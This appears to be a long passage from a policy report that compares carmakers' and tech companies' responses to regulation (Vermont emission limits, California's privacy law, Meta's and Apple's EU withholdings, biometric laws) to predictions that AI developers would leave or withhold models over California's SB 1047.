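Each company's fleet had to meet two limits on average emissions, one for cars and the smallest trucks and one for larger trucks. *A Closer Look at Green Mountain Chrysler v. Crombie* (Leske, 2008), an article by one of Vermont's lawyers in the case, reports that the first limit would fall from 323 grams of carbon dioxide per mile in 2009 to 205 in 2016, and the second from 439 to 332.

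Limits on average emissions like these can give a carmaker a reason to withhold vehicles. Suppose a company sells two large trucks in Vermont, one emitting 300 grams per mile and the other 400, and 100 people want each. Its average would be 350, above the 2016 limit of 332. If it changes nothing else, it can comply by selling no more than 47 of the higher-emitting trucks. Carmakers made essentially this argument in their complaint. Vermonters bought a different mix of vehicles from Californians, so a company whose sales complied in California might have to limit sales of some of the same models in Vermont.

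At trial, according to Autoblog (2007), General Motors and DaimlerChrysler claimed that they could not meet the standard and would have to pull out of Vermont. The threat was more believable there than in California, because Vermont had only about 0.3 percent of the national market and a carmaker could have given it up with little loss.

According to ENN's *A Very Green Environmental Ruling, From The Green State*, Judge William Sessions heard the case without a jury over 16 days in April and May 2007. The two sides argued mostly about whether Vermont was illegally regulating fuel economy, which federal law lets only the national government do. The predictions of withdrawal mattered because federal fuel standards have to be technically feasible and economically practicable. The companies argued that if Vermont's limits would empty the showrooms and destroy jobs, they conflicted with what Congress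 wanted.

Sessions ruled for Vermont on 12 September. He held that once EPA waives the ban for a California standard, that standard counts as a federal vehicle rule, which federal officials must consider when they set fuel economy requirements. He also concluded that the limits were not disguised fuel economy standards, because companies could comply in several ways, such as preventing leaks from air conditioners or selling cars that ran on ethanol.

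In *Green Mountain Chrysler Plymouth Dodge Jeep v. Crombie*, Judge Sessions weighed testimony on feasibility from the manufacturers and their main expert, Thomas Austin, against that of K.G. Duleep, who testified for Vermont. Sessions found that Austin had left out or underrated technologies that could lower emissions. He also noted that the carmakers had advertised their progress on some of the same technologies and had met earlier standards after similar warnings. They did not convince him that they would be unable to meet the new standards.

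The rules gave Leske another reason to doubt a withdrawal. He explains that a company that missed the required average had up to five years to make up the shortfall, and that it could save credits from years when it beat the average or buy them from a competitor. Air conditioning credits alone were worth at least 10 grams per mile in the early years, out of a total reduction of roughly 120.

The carmakers had the burden of proof, so Sessions only had to find their evidence unpersuasive, and his ruling does not prove that they were bluffing. Later events did not cleanly test their prediction either. EPA refused California's waiver in 2008, which delayed the limits in every state, and granted it only in mid-2009. By then the carmakers had agreed to drop their lawsuits in return for a single national standard. ACEEE's *State and Local Policy Database* records that California's rules were harmonised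 with the federal ones for the 2012 to 2016 models. The Climate Litigation Database's *Green Mountain Chrysler Plymouth Dodge Jeep v. Crombie* lists a motion to dismiss the Vermont case in April 2010.

The national limits for 2016 were about as strict as California's would have been. The industry complied, partly by using saved credits, and kept selling cars in Vermont. So the carmakers were wrong that the technology was out of reach. We still don't know whether they would have restricted sales in a few small states if the rest of the country had kept weaker rules.

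### Diesel trucks in 2024 and 2025

Truck makers later did much of what the carmakers had threatened in Vermont. California's Advanced Clean Trucks rule requires a growing share of each manufacturer's truck sales in the state to be zero-emission, starting with the 2024 models. A company can raise that share by selling more electric trucks or fewer diesels. *FY25 Dealer Overview* (Cota, 2025), a presentation for Vermont's vehicle dealers about a similar rule for cars, lists "sell fewer total vehicles" as one of three ways to comply. Another is buying credits from other companies.

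If 10 percent of sales must be electric, a company that sells four electric trucks may sell only 36 diesels unless it buys credits or makes up the shortfall later. Electric trucks cost far more than diesels and needed chargers that many depots did not have. In 2024 several manufacturers therefore told their California dealers that they would supply diesel trucks only in proportion to the electric trucks the dealers sold. That December, Daimler Truck North America suspended sales of new diesel trucks meant for Oregon, where the same rule was about to take effect.

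CARB answered that the sales rule did not require anyone to ration diesels and that manufacturers could use credits instead. That was correct, but rationing was a foreseeable response to it. A separate California limit on nitrogen oxides made compliant diesel engines scarce at the same time, so the sales rule probably explains only part of the shortage. CARB relaxed the sales rule in late 2024 by giving manufacturers three years instead of one to make up a shortfall.

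The companies had already negotiated other concessions. Under the Clean Truck Partnership of July 2023, Daimler, Volvo, Paccar, International and others promised to follow California's standards whether or not the state had the legal authority to impose them. In return they got more lead time and looser nitrogen oxide limits, according to Flanakin's *Gavin Newsom's "Clean Truck" Mandate, An Act of Utter Stupidity*, a hostile account of the truck rules.

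In August 2025 the US Justice Department told the truck makers to stop honouring the agreement, and four of them sued California to get out of it. CARB then sued them for breach of contract. On 31 October a federal judge barred the state from enforcing the agreement while the case continued. The truck makers had made the agreement to secure easier rules, but it lasted only until the federal government opposed it, which is a reason for caution about AI developers' voluntary safety commitments.

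### The fight over the waivers

By then California's authority to set its own standards was in doubt. In May 2025 Congress passed three resolutions to cancel waivers that EPA had granted the state, and President Trump signed them on 12 June. The resolutions covered the truck sales rule, the nitrogen oxide limits for trucks, and Advanced Clean Cars II, which would phase out sales of new gasoline cars by 2035 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). California and 10 other states sued the day Trump signed them.

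Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which lets it overturn recent agency rules by a simple majority. The dispute is about whether a waiver is a rule. Mondaq's *Clearing The Air* (2026) notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, and the Senate's parliamentarian had both advised that a waiver is an order on a single application, and the act does not cover such orders.

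Advanced Clean Cars II required 35 percent of 2026 models to be zero-emission or plug-in hybrid, according to the Western Interstate Energy Board's *EV Policies*. The carmakers' main trade association called such mandates unachievable. Congress passed the resolutions before anyone could find out whether companies would have met the target, bought credits or held back gasoline cars.

Carmakers now have little reason to withhold vehicles from California. In November 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) pointed out that the state still let them certify vehicles to the federal standards instead, and that a federal court had relied on this when it refused to block the three regulations. Some carmakers have still followed the stricter state rules. The California Air Resources Board's *Drive Forward Leaders* recognises those that voluntarily certified at least 90 percent of their 2026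 passenger vehicles for California to the state's 2022 regulations. They may have already finished designing the cars, or they may expect California to win in court.

On 12 June 2026 EPA sent Congress four more waivers, some of them many years old, so that Congress could cancel them too. California sued ten days later. On 2 September a federal judge in Washington ordered EPA to temporarily restore the four waivers to their previous status (Beamer 2026, *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California's Vehicle Pollution Standards*). The ruling did not revive the three waivers canceled in 2025. In October California asked the same court to void EPA's move permanently (Chiem 2026, *Calif. Asks DC Judge To Void EPA's 'Unlawful' Waiver Moves*). The Justice Department has also joined private lawsuits against the truck rules.

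### How well the comparison fits AI

The comparison between carmakers and AI developers works best for withholding products. Carmakers kept selling in California but dropped a diesel engine or rationed a type of truck when adapting it would have cost more than the lost sales were worth. An AI developer could do the same with a single model or feature.

The truck rule set a required share of sales, so a manufacturer could move closer to compliance by selling fewer diesel trucks. SB 1047 set no such share, so withholding a model from Californians would have helped a developer based in San Francisco much less.

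Carmakers also had a clearer idea of what the law required. Emission limits are numbers that a laboratory can test a car against, and companies get years of notice. SB 1047's "reasonable care" standard was much vaguer, and a company unsure whether its product complies may hold it back even if it could have met a clear standard cheaply.

Congress has expressly allowed California to set its own car emission standards and other states to adopt identical ones. California has no such permission for AI, so a developer could bring constitutional challenges that a carmaker could not. Other states can write their own AI laws without matching California's, so a developer may face several different sets of rules, while carmakers face only two. However, California does not need approval from the EPA or any other federal agency before an AI law takes effect.

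California can also enforce rules on cars more easily than rules on AI models. Cars reach buyers through licensed dealers, and the state can refuse to register a car that breaks the rules. Californians could get a withheld AI model far more easily than a withheld car.

The car industry is the least useful precedent for relocation. Detroit's engineers worked in Michigan before California regulated exhaust and stayed there afterwards, and the standards never governed how they ran their laboratories. SB 1047, by contrast, would have regulated the training of models, much of which developers plan in California. Tesla, the closest Californian test case, moved its headquarters to Texas in 2021, but emission rules were probably not the cause. The company earned large sums by selling credits to competitors that missed their zero-emission targets, and it went on building and selling cars in California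 after the move.

AI developers can also reverse a decision to withhold a product much faster than carmakers can. Volkswagen needed new engines, new fuel and new certification before it could offer diesels in California again, which took about five years. A developer that has blocked Californians from using a finished model can give them access within hours, so it risks less by withholding the model while it waits to see how strictly the state will enforce a new law.

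## Did companies leave or withhold services after California's privacy law?

There is no well-known case of a company leaving California, or refusing to serve Californians, because of the California Consumer Privacy Act. Most websites that responded to the law added a link to their homepages. Many showed the link to visitors across the country, while some showed it only where a law required it. Many other websites did not comply.

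Senator Wiener cited the privacy law as a precedent when he dismissed the predictions about SB 1047. In one respect it is a better test than the emission standards, because a website can block visitors from one state far more cheaply than a carmaker can redesign or withdraw a car.

### What the act requires

The act began as a 2018 ballot initiative led by Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer. Legislators offered to pass a slightly milder law if he withdrew the initiative, and they approved that law unanimously on 28 June 2018. It took effect on 1 January 2020. Voters strengthened it in November 2020, and most of the changes took effect in 2023.

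Californians can ask a company what personal information it holds about them, have the company delete it, and order the company to stop selling it. "Selling" includes passing data to another business in return for anything of value, so it covers much routine online advertising. A company that sells data must have a homepage link, originally titled "Do Not Sell My Personal Information". Companies may not refuse service to people for using these rights.

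The act covers for-profit companies that do business in California and pass one of three thresholds: $25 million in annual revenue, data on 100,000 Californians or households (50,000 before 2023), or half of their revenue from selling personal information. A company that moved to Texas and kept its Californian customers would still have had to comply.

### Whether anyone predicted departures

In his August 2024 reply to OpenAI, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, Wiener wrote that the technology industry had also predicted departures "when California passed its data privacy law, with that fear never materializing". He did not name anyone who made the prediction. The best-documented public warnings from 2018 and 2019 were about costs, confusion and damage to the economy.

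The main opposition group, the Committee to Protect California Jobs, campaigned under the slogan "Don't Disconnect California". *Silicon Valley, Health Insurers Say Privacy Measure a "Direct Threat To California"* (Powers, 2018) quotes Peter Leroe-Munoz of the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, who called the initiative a "direct threat to California's technology leadership". He said it would "wall off California from the way the internet works elsewhere" and threaten more than 1.7 million Californians employed in technology. He expected businesses to change how they operated and did not say that any would leave, though his warning comes close to a prediction of innovation flight.

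Facebook, Google, Verizon, Comcast and AT&T each gave $200,000 to fight the initiative, according to Government Technology. Facebook later dropped out of the campaign and said it hoped the Legislature would find a better solution. By the day the act passed, opponents had raised $2.15 million and supporters $3.05 million, according to Ballotpedia's *California Consumer Personal Information Disclosure and Sale Initiative (2018)*. Nearly all of the supporters' money came from Mactaggart.

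Some opponents also knew that leaving California would not help companies avoid the law. *Fight California's Proposed Privacy Law, ANA Tells Advertisers*, Manatt's article on the advertising industry's opposition, pointed out that the initiative would apply to out-of-state companies that did substantial business in California.

After the act passed, its critics mostly argued that it would be expensive. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, estimated in *The Costs of an Unnecessarily Stringent Federal Data Privacy Law* (2019) that a federal law with similar provisions could cost the country about $122 billion a year, or $483 per adult. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, warned of a "significant negative impact on the California economy" and said start-ups would probably face higher compliance costs than other firms.

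Based on the public record, Wiener was right that no exodus followed the privacy law, but probably wrong to suggest that the industry had loudly predicted one. That weakens his argument, because a prediction that few people made provides little evidence of how reliable such predictions are. Someone may still have threatened to leave in testimony or in a private meeting.

### The $55 billion estimate

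California requires an economic assessment of any major regulation, so the Attorney General's office commissioned one from a consulting firm. *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Roland-Holst, Evans and colleagues, 2019) gave the most widely quoted estimate of the initial cost of complying with the act, about $55 billion, or 1.8 percent of the state's economic output.

They called this a back-of-the-envelope figure. They assumed that three quarters of all Californian businesses, about 570,000, would have to comply, and that each would spend an amount that depended on its size:

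- $50,000 with fewer than 20 employees;
- $100,000 with 20 to 100;
- $450,000 with 100 to 500;
- $2 million with more than 500.

Roland-Holst and colleagues based these cost estimates on a survey by TrustArc, a company that sells privacy compliance services. The survey covered only firms with more than 500 employees, but nearly 99 percent of California businesses are smaller than that. They acknowledged that they had very possibly overestimated small firms' costs, and called the total an upper bound.

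Even the $2 million figure for large firms looks high. In the survey, 81 percent of firms expected to spend less than $1 million, 15 percent between $1 million and $5 million, and 4 percent more than $5 million. If each firm below $5 million spent the midpoint of its range, the top 4 percent would have to spend about $32 million each to bring the average to $2 million.

The number of firms was just as uncertain. Roland-Holst and colleagues estimated that 15,643 Californian firms exceeded the revenue threshold. At the assumed costs, those firms would spend about $22 billion. The other $33 billion comes from smaller businesses, which the act covers only if they handle a lot of personal data or earn most of their revenue from selling it. The total includes more than 50,000 construction firms.

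The estimate also left out some costs, such as those of companies outside California that serve Californians. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Comments on the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)* argued that the true costs were higher and far exceeded the benefits. The California Department of Finance (2019) accepted the method but wrote that the initial cost "may be up to" $55 billion. It noted that many large firms might have less to change because they had already adapted to European privacy rules.

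The total cost, whatever its exact size, was spread over many companies. An initial cost of $2 million is a small fraction of what a large company earns from Californians. Roland-Holst and colleagues expected Californian firms to suffer only a small competitive disadvantage. They reasoned that a business large enough to compete across the country would mostly face rivals that also had Californian customers and so bore the same costs.

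Business groups were still warning about costs years later. In *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, the consultants Genest and Williams (2024) told the California Chamber of Commerce that new rules under the act would probably cause "a substantial net loss" to businesses, consumers and governments in the state.

### Companies that gave the rights to everyone

In November 2019, seven weeks before the act took effect, Microsoft announced that it would extend the act's "core rights" to all its customers in the United States (Brody, *Microsoft Will Extend Protection Promised by California Consumer Privacy Act*, 12 November 2019). Because Microsoft has its headquarters in Washington state, it was deciding whether to treat Californians differently from its other customers, not whether to leave California.

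Microsoft had already done most of the work needed to comply with California's law. In 2018 it extended the main rights in the European Union's privacy law to customers around the world, and it said many users would find those controls stronger than the new Californian ones. More than 10 million Americans had already used its privacy dashboard. The decision would have been harder for a company that had to build such controls from scratch, or for one that depended on selling data.

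The company also had a political motive. It urged other states and Congress to go further than California, as Vogel's account of the California effect would predict.

Before the act passed, Justin Brookman of Consumers Union predicted that many companies would do the same. He reasoned that most would rather apply one rule to the whole country than guess which visitors were in California, according to KQED's *Do Not Sell My Personal Information*.

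A later study largely supports him. Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time*, visited 1,016 popular websites twice a month from January to July 2023. They used connections that made them appear to be in California, Virginia, Colorado, Utah or Illinois. Illinois had no comparable privacy law, and Utah's had not yet taken effect. They found an opt-out link in at least one state on 581 of the sites:

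| Where the link appeared | Websites | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All five states | 453 | 78.0% |
| California and Virginia only | 55 | 9.5% |
| California, Virginia and Colorado only | 25 | 4.3% |
| Every state except Illinois | 13 | 2.2% |
| California only | 9 | 1.5% |
| Other combinations | 26 | 4.5% |

But a link does not always give people outside California the same rights as Californians. Walmart showed the link in Illinois, but when Tran and colleagues selected that state as their residence, the site displayed the message "additional requests are not available in your state of residence". Lumen, a telecommunications company, let Californians opt out of both the sale and the sharing of their data, but offered Virginians a narrower choice that matched Virginia's law. The 78 percent is therefore an upper limit on the share of these sites that treated everyone alike.

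### Companies that gave them only where they had to

Some websites did guess which visitors were in California. Van Nortwick and Wilson (2022), in *Setting the Bar Low*, looked for the "Do Not Sell" link on 497,870 English-language homepages in the summer of 2020 and found it on 9,838, about 2 percent. They ran this first search from Boston, so they would have missed sites that showed the link only to visitors with Californian IP addresses.

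Later that year they visited the sites from Boston and California at the same time, with both browsers set to report a Californian location, so the main difference was the internet address. If only the visitor with the Californian address received the link, the site's server was probably using the address to decide who saw it. They found websites that hid the link this way, which shows that geofencing a legal right was already practical in the act's first year.

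The timing of the 2023 results also shows geofencing, with some companies evidently adding the link in one state at a time as each deadline arrived. At the start of that year, nearly 100 more sites showed the link in California than in Virginia, whose law had just taken effect, but the gap had mostly closed by March. The number in Colorado rose sharply around July, when that state's law took effect.

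In 2023 the advertising industry's standards body released the Global Privacy Platform, a shared format that websites use to tell advertisers what each visitor has agreed to. A single message can contain separate sections for California, other states and Europe. *One String to Rule Them All* (Aziz and Wilson, 2026) found the format on 15.4 percent of 7,896 popular websites visited from Californian addresses between August and November 2025.

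In practice, the tool does little for users. Aziz and Wilson found that 82.7 percent of the advertisers in their data never received a message in this format or the older Californian one. Opting out by any method only slightly reduced the amount of advertising material the sites loaded.

Of the 496 sites that Tran and colleagues thought the act probably covered, 147 did not even have an opt-out link. Only 43 of those 147 stated that they did not sell personal information, and another 41 did not mention the act or the right to opt out. *PrivAudit* (2026) cites a separate test of the whole opt-out process on 330 websites, in which nearly 30 percent of requests failed.

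A company that can ignore a law at little risk has no reason to leave because of it. Some of the companies that stayed therefore never bore the costs that opponents warned about, which seriously weakens the act as a precedent.

### Companies that blocked Californians or closed

Documented cases of companies blocking Californians are very hard to find, even though some American newspapers had blocked European readers rather than comply with the EU's privacy law. A Chicago newspaper has few paying readers in Europe, but an American company with customers nationwide usually has many in California.

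The best available check covers only the largest sites. In *(Un)clear and (In)conspicuous*, O'Connor, Siebel and colleagues (2020) visited the 500 most popular American websites from a Californian address in July 2020, just as enforcement began. Fourteen returned errors. Most had not responded at the web address the researchers tried, and two appear to have been malware sites that had gone offline. At most four of the 500 could have blocked Californians on purpose. The researchers would not have noticed a site that loaded normally but refused to open accounts for Californians, and small services may have closed without anyone recording why.

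Data brokers, whose main business is collecting and selling personal information, had the strongest reason to stop doing business in California. Roland-Holst and colleagues expected the privacy law to force them to change fundamentally how they operated. Yet hundreds still register with the state each year under a separate law.

Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Tesla announced moves to Texas after California's privacy law took effect. Neither cited the law as a reason, and moving would not have ended their duties under it.

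Roland-Holst and colleagues expected small companies to bear a disproportionate share of the costs at first, as small firms had under Europe's privacy law. They expected the gap to narrow once specialist companies sold cheap help with compliance. This was a forecast, and a firm that struggles with a law does not necessarily leave because of it.

The act's effect on new companies is harder to judge because nobody can observe how many would have started in California without it. It did not stop investors from backing Californian AI companies. The Bay Area received more than half of the world's investment in AI startups in 2023, three years after the act took effect.

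### How far other states followed

By August 2019, legislators in nine states had introduced bills that followed all or part of California's model, according to Roland-Holst and colleagues. Aziz and Wilson now count online privacy laws in 18 states besides California. The total depends on which laws one includes. For example, Florida's applies mainly to very large companies.

Most of these states did not copy California's text. Tran and colleagues describe Colorado's law as somewhat weaker than California's at protecting consumers, and Virginia's and Utah's as much weaker. California prescribes the exact words of the opt-out link, while the other three only require companies to give notice and accept requests. Utah's law covers a company only if it has at least $25 million in revenue and also handles data on enough people, whereas in California that revenue alone is enough. Colorado's law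 is broader in one way, because it also covers non-profits.

States have moved closer together on automatic opt-outs. A person can set a browser to send every website a signal, such as Global Privacy Control, that refuses the sale of their data. Most of the state laws now require companies to honour these signals, according to *Remarks on the Relevance of Privacy Expectations for Default Opt-out Settings* (2026). But several, including Colorado's, generally bar ordinary browsers from sending the signal by default, so fewer people use it.

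Congress came close to replacing this patchwork in 2022, when a House committee approved a national privacy bill by 53 votes to 2. According to Tran and colleagues, the bill would have overridden stricter state laws, and House Speaker Nancy Pelosi blocked it after California's governor and chief privacy regulator objected. Two years later Pelosi opposed SB 1047, so her support for strict California rules did not extend to AI.

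California's privacy law therefore spread more loosely than its emission standards, which other states must copy exactly if they adopt them. A company that follows California's privacy rules everywhere gives people in most other states more protection than their own laws require, and it can withdraw the extra protection at any time.

### How well the comparison fits AI

The privacy act covers at least thousands of companies, while SB 1047 would have covered a handful, so far more companies had the chance to abandon California over the privacy act. Blocking Californians would have taken little engineering work, but almost no companies did it. This is good evidence that a company with many Californian customers will not give them up over ordinary compliance costs.

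SB 1047's penalties could have been much larger than the privacy act's. A violation of the privacy act originally carried a civil penalty of up to $2,500, or $7,500 if it was intentional. Although a company can commit thousands of violations at once, the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid only $1.2 million in the first public settlement, in 2022. Under SB 1047, a first harmful violation involving a $1 billion training run could have cost a company $100 million, before any damages. A privacy violation also would not normally expose a company to claims for mass casualties, and the privacy act has no equivalent to SB 1047's ban on releasing a dangerous model.

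Developers would also have found SB 1047 harder to ignore than the privacy law. The state cannot inspect every website, but it could easily have watched the few companies that train frontier models, so a developer that disliked the bill would have had to comply or leave.

A developer also could not have limited its compliance to Californians as easily as a website can. A website can turn a privacy right on or off for each visitor after it has built the rest of its service. The websites that showed their opt-out links only in certain states avoided, at little cost, both changing their business nationwide and giving up California. SB 1047's duties before training applied to the whole model, so a developer could not have confined them to Californians without training it twice.

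## Where have technology companies withheld products because of regulation?

Technology companies often withhold products from places where they find the law too strict, too costly or too unclear. Meta refused to license some of its AI models to European developers, Apple has kept its new version of Siri off European iPhones, and Amazon's Ring left face recognition out of its doorbells in Illinois and Texas. Usually the company held back something new and kept selling everything else. A few companies closed a whole service, mostly in small markets.

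These cases are the best evidence for the prediction that developers would withhold models from Californians, but they are not evidence of relocation.

### Meta's multimodal models in Europe

Lofgren warned that developers might not release models in California, and she cited a decision that Meta had announced three weeks earlier. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), Meta planned to release a multimodal version of Llama, its family of open-weight models, but not in the European Union. Meta blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment".

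Axios reported that Meta's decision to keep its multimodal AI models out of Europe was about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, while Techzine's *Why Meta will keep its multimodal AI models out of Europe* attributed it to the EU's AI Act. In May 2024 Meta had announced that it would train future models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and it let European users opt out. In June, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Meta's lead privacy regulator in the EU, asked it to delay the training, according to Engadget's *Meta AI is coming to Europe this week*. Regulators across Europe then sent Meta dozens of questions.

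The GDPR did not obviously require Meta to withhold the model. During the same dispute, Meta planned to release a larger text-only model in the EU and the multimodal model in the United Kingdom, which has a nearly identical privacy law. Meta said EU regulators took much longer than others to interpret existing law. If that was the real reason, the case is a fairly good precedent for SB 1047, because courts could have taken years to settle what the bill meant by reasonable care.

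Meta released Llama 3.2 on 25 September 2024, according to its *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024). The terms of use granted no rights in the multimodal versions to people living in the EU or to companies with their principal place of business there. Meta also blocked downloads from the EU on Hugging Face, as Durner notes in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*. It repeated the exclusion in its 2025 terms for Llama 4, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces. The Decoder pointed out that the exclusion did not apply to people who only used a finished product.

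The exclusion therefore hurt Europe's developers more than its consumers. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that a company based outside the EU could build a product on the models, sell it to Europeans, and even have staff in its European office work on it, while a company based in France could do none of this. Similar terms for California would have barred many of the state's start-ups from using the models while letting a Texan competitor sell to Californians, which would have given those start-ups a reason to relocate.

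Like Meta, the Chinese company Tencent wrote such limits into a licence. *Hunyuan License?*, a forum post by Arunderan, quotes the terms for a video model that Tencent released in December 2024. The terms exclude the EU, the UK and South Korea, and the quoted passage gives no reason.

Meta released its AI products in the EU in stages. Its chat assistant, Meta AI, arrived in March 2025 in six European languages, according to ANSA's *Meta AI to be rolled out in Italy, EU* (2025), but at first it handled only text. That May, the Irish regulator let Meta begin training AI on Europeans' public posts, after the company improved its notices and made it easier to object.

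By 2026 Meta was releasing new multimodal models in the EU without delay. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives 8 April 2026 as the date Muse Spark, a model trained on text, images, video and audio, entered the EU market. AIAL's *Muse Spark* (2026), an evaluation by a Dublin research group, gives the same date for the model's original publication. Meta trained the model partly on public Facebook and Instagram posts, the kind of data at the centre of the 2024 dispute.

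Meta then released open-weight models. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a smaller multimodal model, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no territorial limits, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reported an open-weight version of the larger Muse Spark in October. Muse Glimmer came almost two years after Llama 3.2, and Meta's FAQ still listed the European exclusion for the old Llama models that August.

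Meta still staggers some launches by country. The News International's *Mark Zuckerberg brings AI-powered shopping to UK with Muse* (2026) reports that Meta released its Muse assistant, which can shop and send emails for people, in the United States on 8 September 2026. The UK release followed in late November. The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026) reports that Meta held talks with the British privacy and competition regulators before the UK launch. Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring scheme and made changes intended to give users fairer terms.

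### Apple's delayed features

Apple blames its European delays on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law that requires the largest platforms to make many of their features work with competitors' products. Under the act, a translation feature designed for Apple's AirPods would also have to work with other brands' wireless earbuds (Fortune, 2025). Apple argues that opening its features to other companies' products puts users' private data at risk.

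| Feature | First release elsewhere | Release on iPhones in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence, a set of AI tools | October 2024 | Spring 2025 |
| Live Translation with AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 |
| iPhone Mirroring, which shows the phone's screen on a Mac | September 2024 | Not released by September 2025 |
| Siri AI | Planned for later in 2026 | No date when Apple announced the delay in June 2026 |

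Apple released the first two features in the EU while the DMA was still in force, so it evidently could offer them under the act if it had enough time. iPhone Mirroring has proved harder. In a statement that MacTech (2025) reproduces, Apple said its engineers had still not found a secure way to bring the feature to other companies' devices. Smaller features have also been late. TechRepublic's *Apple* (2025) reports that Apple's vice president of legal, Kyle Andeer, told a Brussels workshop about a delay to Visited Places, which records where a person has been.

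The dispute over Siri AI is bigger because the product is a complete redesign of Apple's assistant. On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that it would not ship Siri AI on European iPhones and iPads with that year's new software. Stan (2026), in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, noted that Apple gave no timeline. Apple released the software on 14 September, and its *Archive* of announcements lists no European launch of Siri AI by the end of that month.

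Apple says regulators would have required it to give any AI assistant wide access to a phone, including the ability to read messages, buy things and open files. InfoCom's *Νέα αντιπαράθεση Apple και ΕΕ για το Siri AI και τον DMA* (2026) describes Apple's proposed alternative, an intermediary called the Trusted System Agent that would give competing assistants the same functions with extra safeguards. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU while it phased in the agent over 18 months, but the European Commission refused. The phase-in would presumably have given Siri a head start over its competitors, the kind of advantage the DMA is meant to prevent.

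The Commission says Apple asked for an exemption and did not develop a solution that complied with the act. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", according to The Straits Times' *Apple delays Siri AI for iPhone users in the EU*.

The DMA seems to have caused the delay, although Regnier was right that nothing in it bans Siri AI. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) states that Europeans will get Siri AI on Macs and on the Vision Pro headset. The EU applies the act's interoperability rules to the iPhone and iPad operating systems but not to the Mac's. Apple is therefore withholding the feature from EU customers only on the devices where the rules apply and on the Apple Watch, which depends on the iPhone.

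### Google and OpenAI in Europe

Google released Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, in the United States and the UK in March 2023. It planned to launch in the EU that June, but the Irish privacy regulator said it had not received a detailed briefing or Google's assessment of the privacy risks. Google postponed the launch, gave users more information and control, and released Bard in the EU on 13 July, less than four months after the US and UK release and about a month after the postponement.

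OpenAI's delays have also been short. It brought ChatGPT's advanced voice mode to the EU in October 2024, about four weeks after most paying American users got it. Sora, its video generator, followed in February 2025, less than three months after its American release. OpenAI said little about which laws were responsible, so these delays are weaker evidence than the Bard case. In January 2026, OpenAI began offering ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, but not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

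A company with products in many countries loses little by launching a few weeks late in some of them. It can launch in the United States first and finish its legal work for other markets afterward, instead of delaying the product everywhere. Under SB 1047, a developer based outside California might likewise have launched elsewhere first and in California later.

### Apps that disappeared after the GDPR

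Small developers often leave a market unnoticed, unlike large companies, which explain their withdrawals in press releases. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel tried to count such losses in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, a 2022 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. They tracked 4.1 million apps in the Google Play store from 2016 to 2019 and compared how many entered and left before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018.

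"GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps" concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to exit the market, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. In an economic model comparing the market's long-run state with and without the law, the GDPR reduced both total app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third. Much of the loss came from apps that were never launched. Developers cannot tell in advance which apps will be popular, so some of those apps would have been successes.

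This is striking evidence of innovation flight, but the study has limits. The GDPR covered apps with European users wherever the developer was based, so there was no obvious group of unaffected apps for comparison. Google also tightened its own rules in 2018, restricting access to call logs and text messages and requiring developers to support recent versions of Android. Those changes could have driven out some of the same apps. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, so losing a third of the apps harmed the public much less than it sounds. Removing an app from the store also withdraws it from everyone, while geofencing would withhold it only in Europe.

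The study is more relevant to small companies than to frontier developers. A hobbyist may abandon a free app rather than work out how to comply with a privacy law, but the companies SB 1047 targeted can afford lawyers. The fall in new apps partly supports Engine's concern about start-ups, although the bill would not have covered most of them directly.

### Features switched off in Illinois and Texas

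American companies also withhold features from individual states. Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get a person's written consent before collecting a scan of their face. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation or $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, and the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that they don't have to show any further harm. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a class action over its photo tagging.

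In January 2018, millions of people used Google's Arts & Culture app to match their selfies with faces in museum paintings, but the feature did not work in Illinois or Texas. The *Chicago Tribune* and other news outlets attributed this to the two states' laws on biometric data. Google also does not offer "familiar face detection", which tells owners who is at the door, on Nest cameras in Illinois.

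A doorbell camera with face recognition can hardly comply with the Illinois law, because although the owner may agree to be scanned, the camera also scans couriers and neighbours, who have signed nothing. Google can still sell its camera there and avoid the risk of lawsuits by leaving that feature out. Sony could not remove face recognition as easily from its robot dog, Aibo, which learns to behave differently with different people. Sony did not sell Aibo in Illinois.

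Texas has a law similar to Illinois's, but only the state's Attorney General can enforce it, and for years companies worried about it less. Google left face recognition on in Nest devices in Texas, and the Attorney General sued over this and other products in 2022. Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion in 2024 over face recognition, and Google agreed to pay nearly as much in 2025 to settle several privacy claims. When Ring introduced its "Familiar Faces" feature in December 2025, it left out Texas and Illinois, as well as Portland, Oregon, which restricts private use of face recognition. Once companies have seen the penalties, the threat of a lawsuit from a state's Attorney General can evidently be enough to make them withhold a product. California's Attorney General would have enforced SB 1047.

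### Whole services closed to one state

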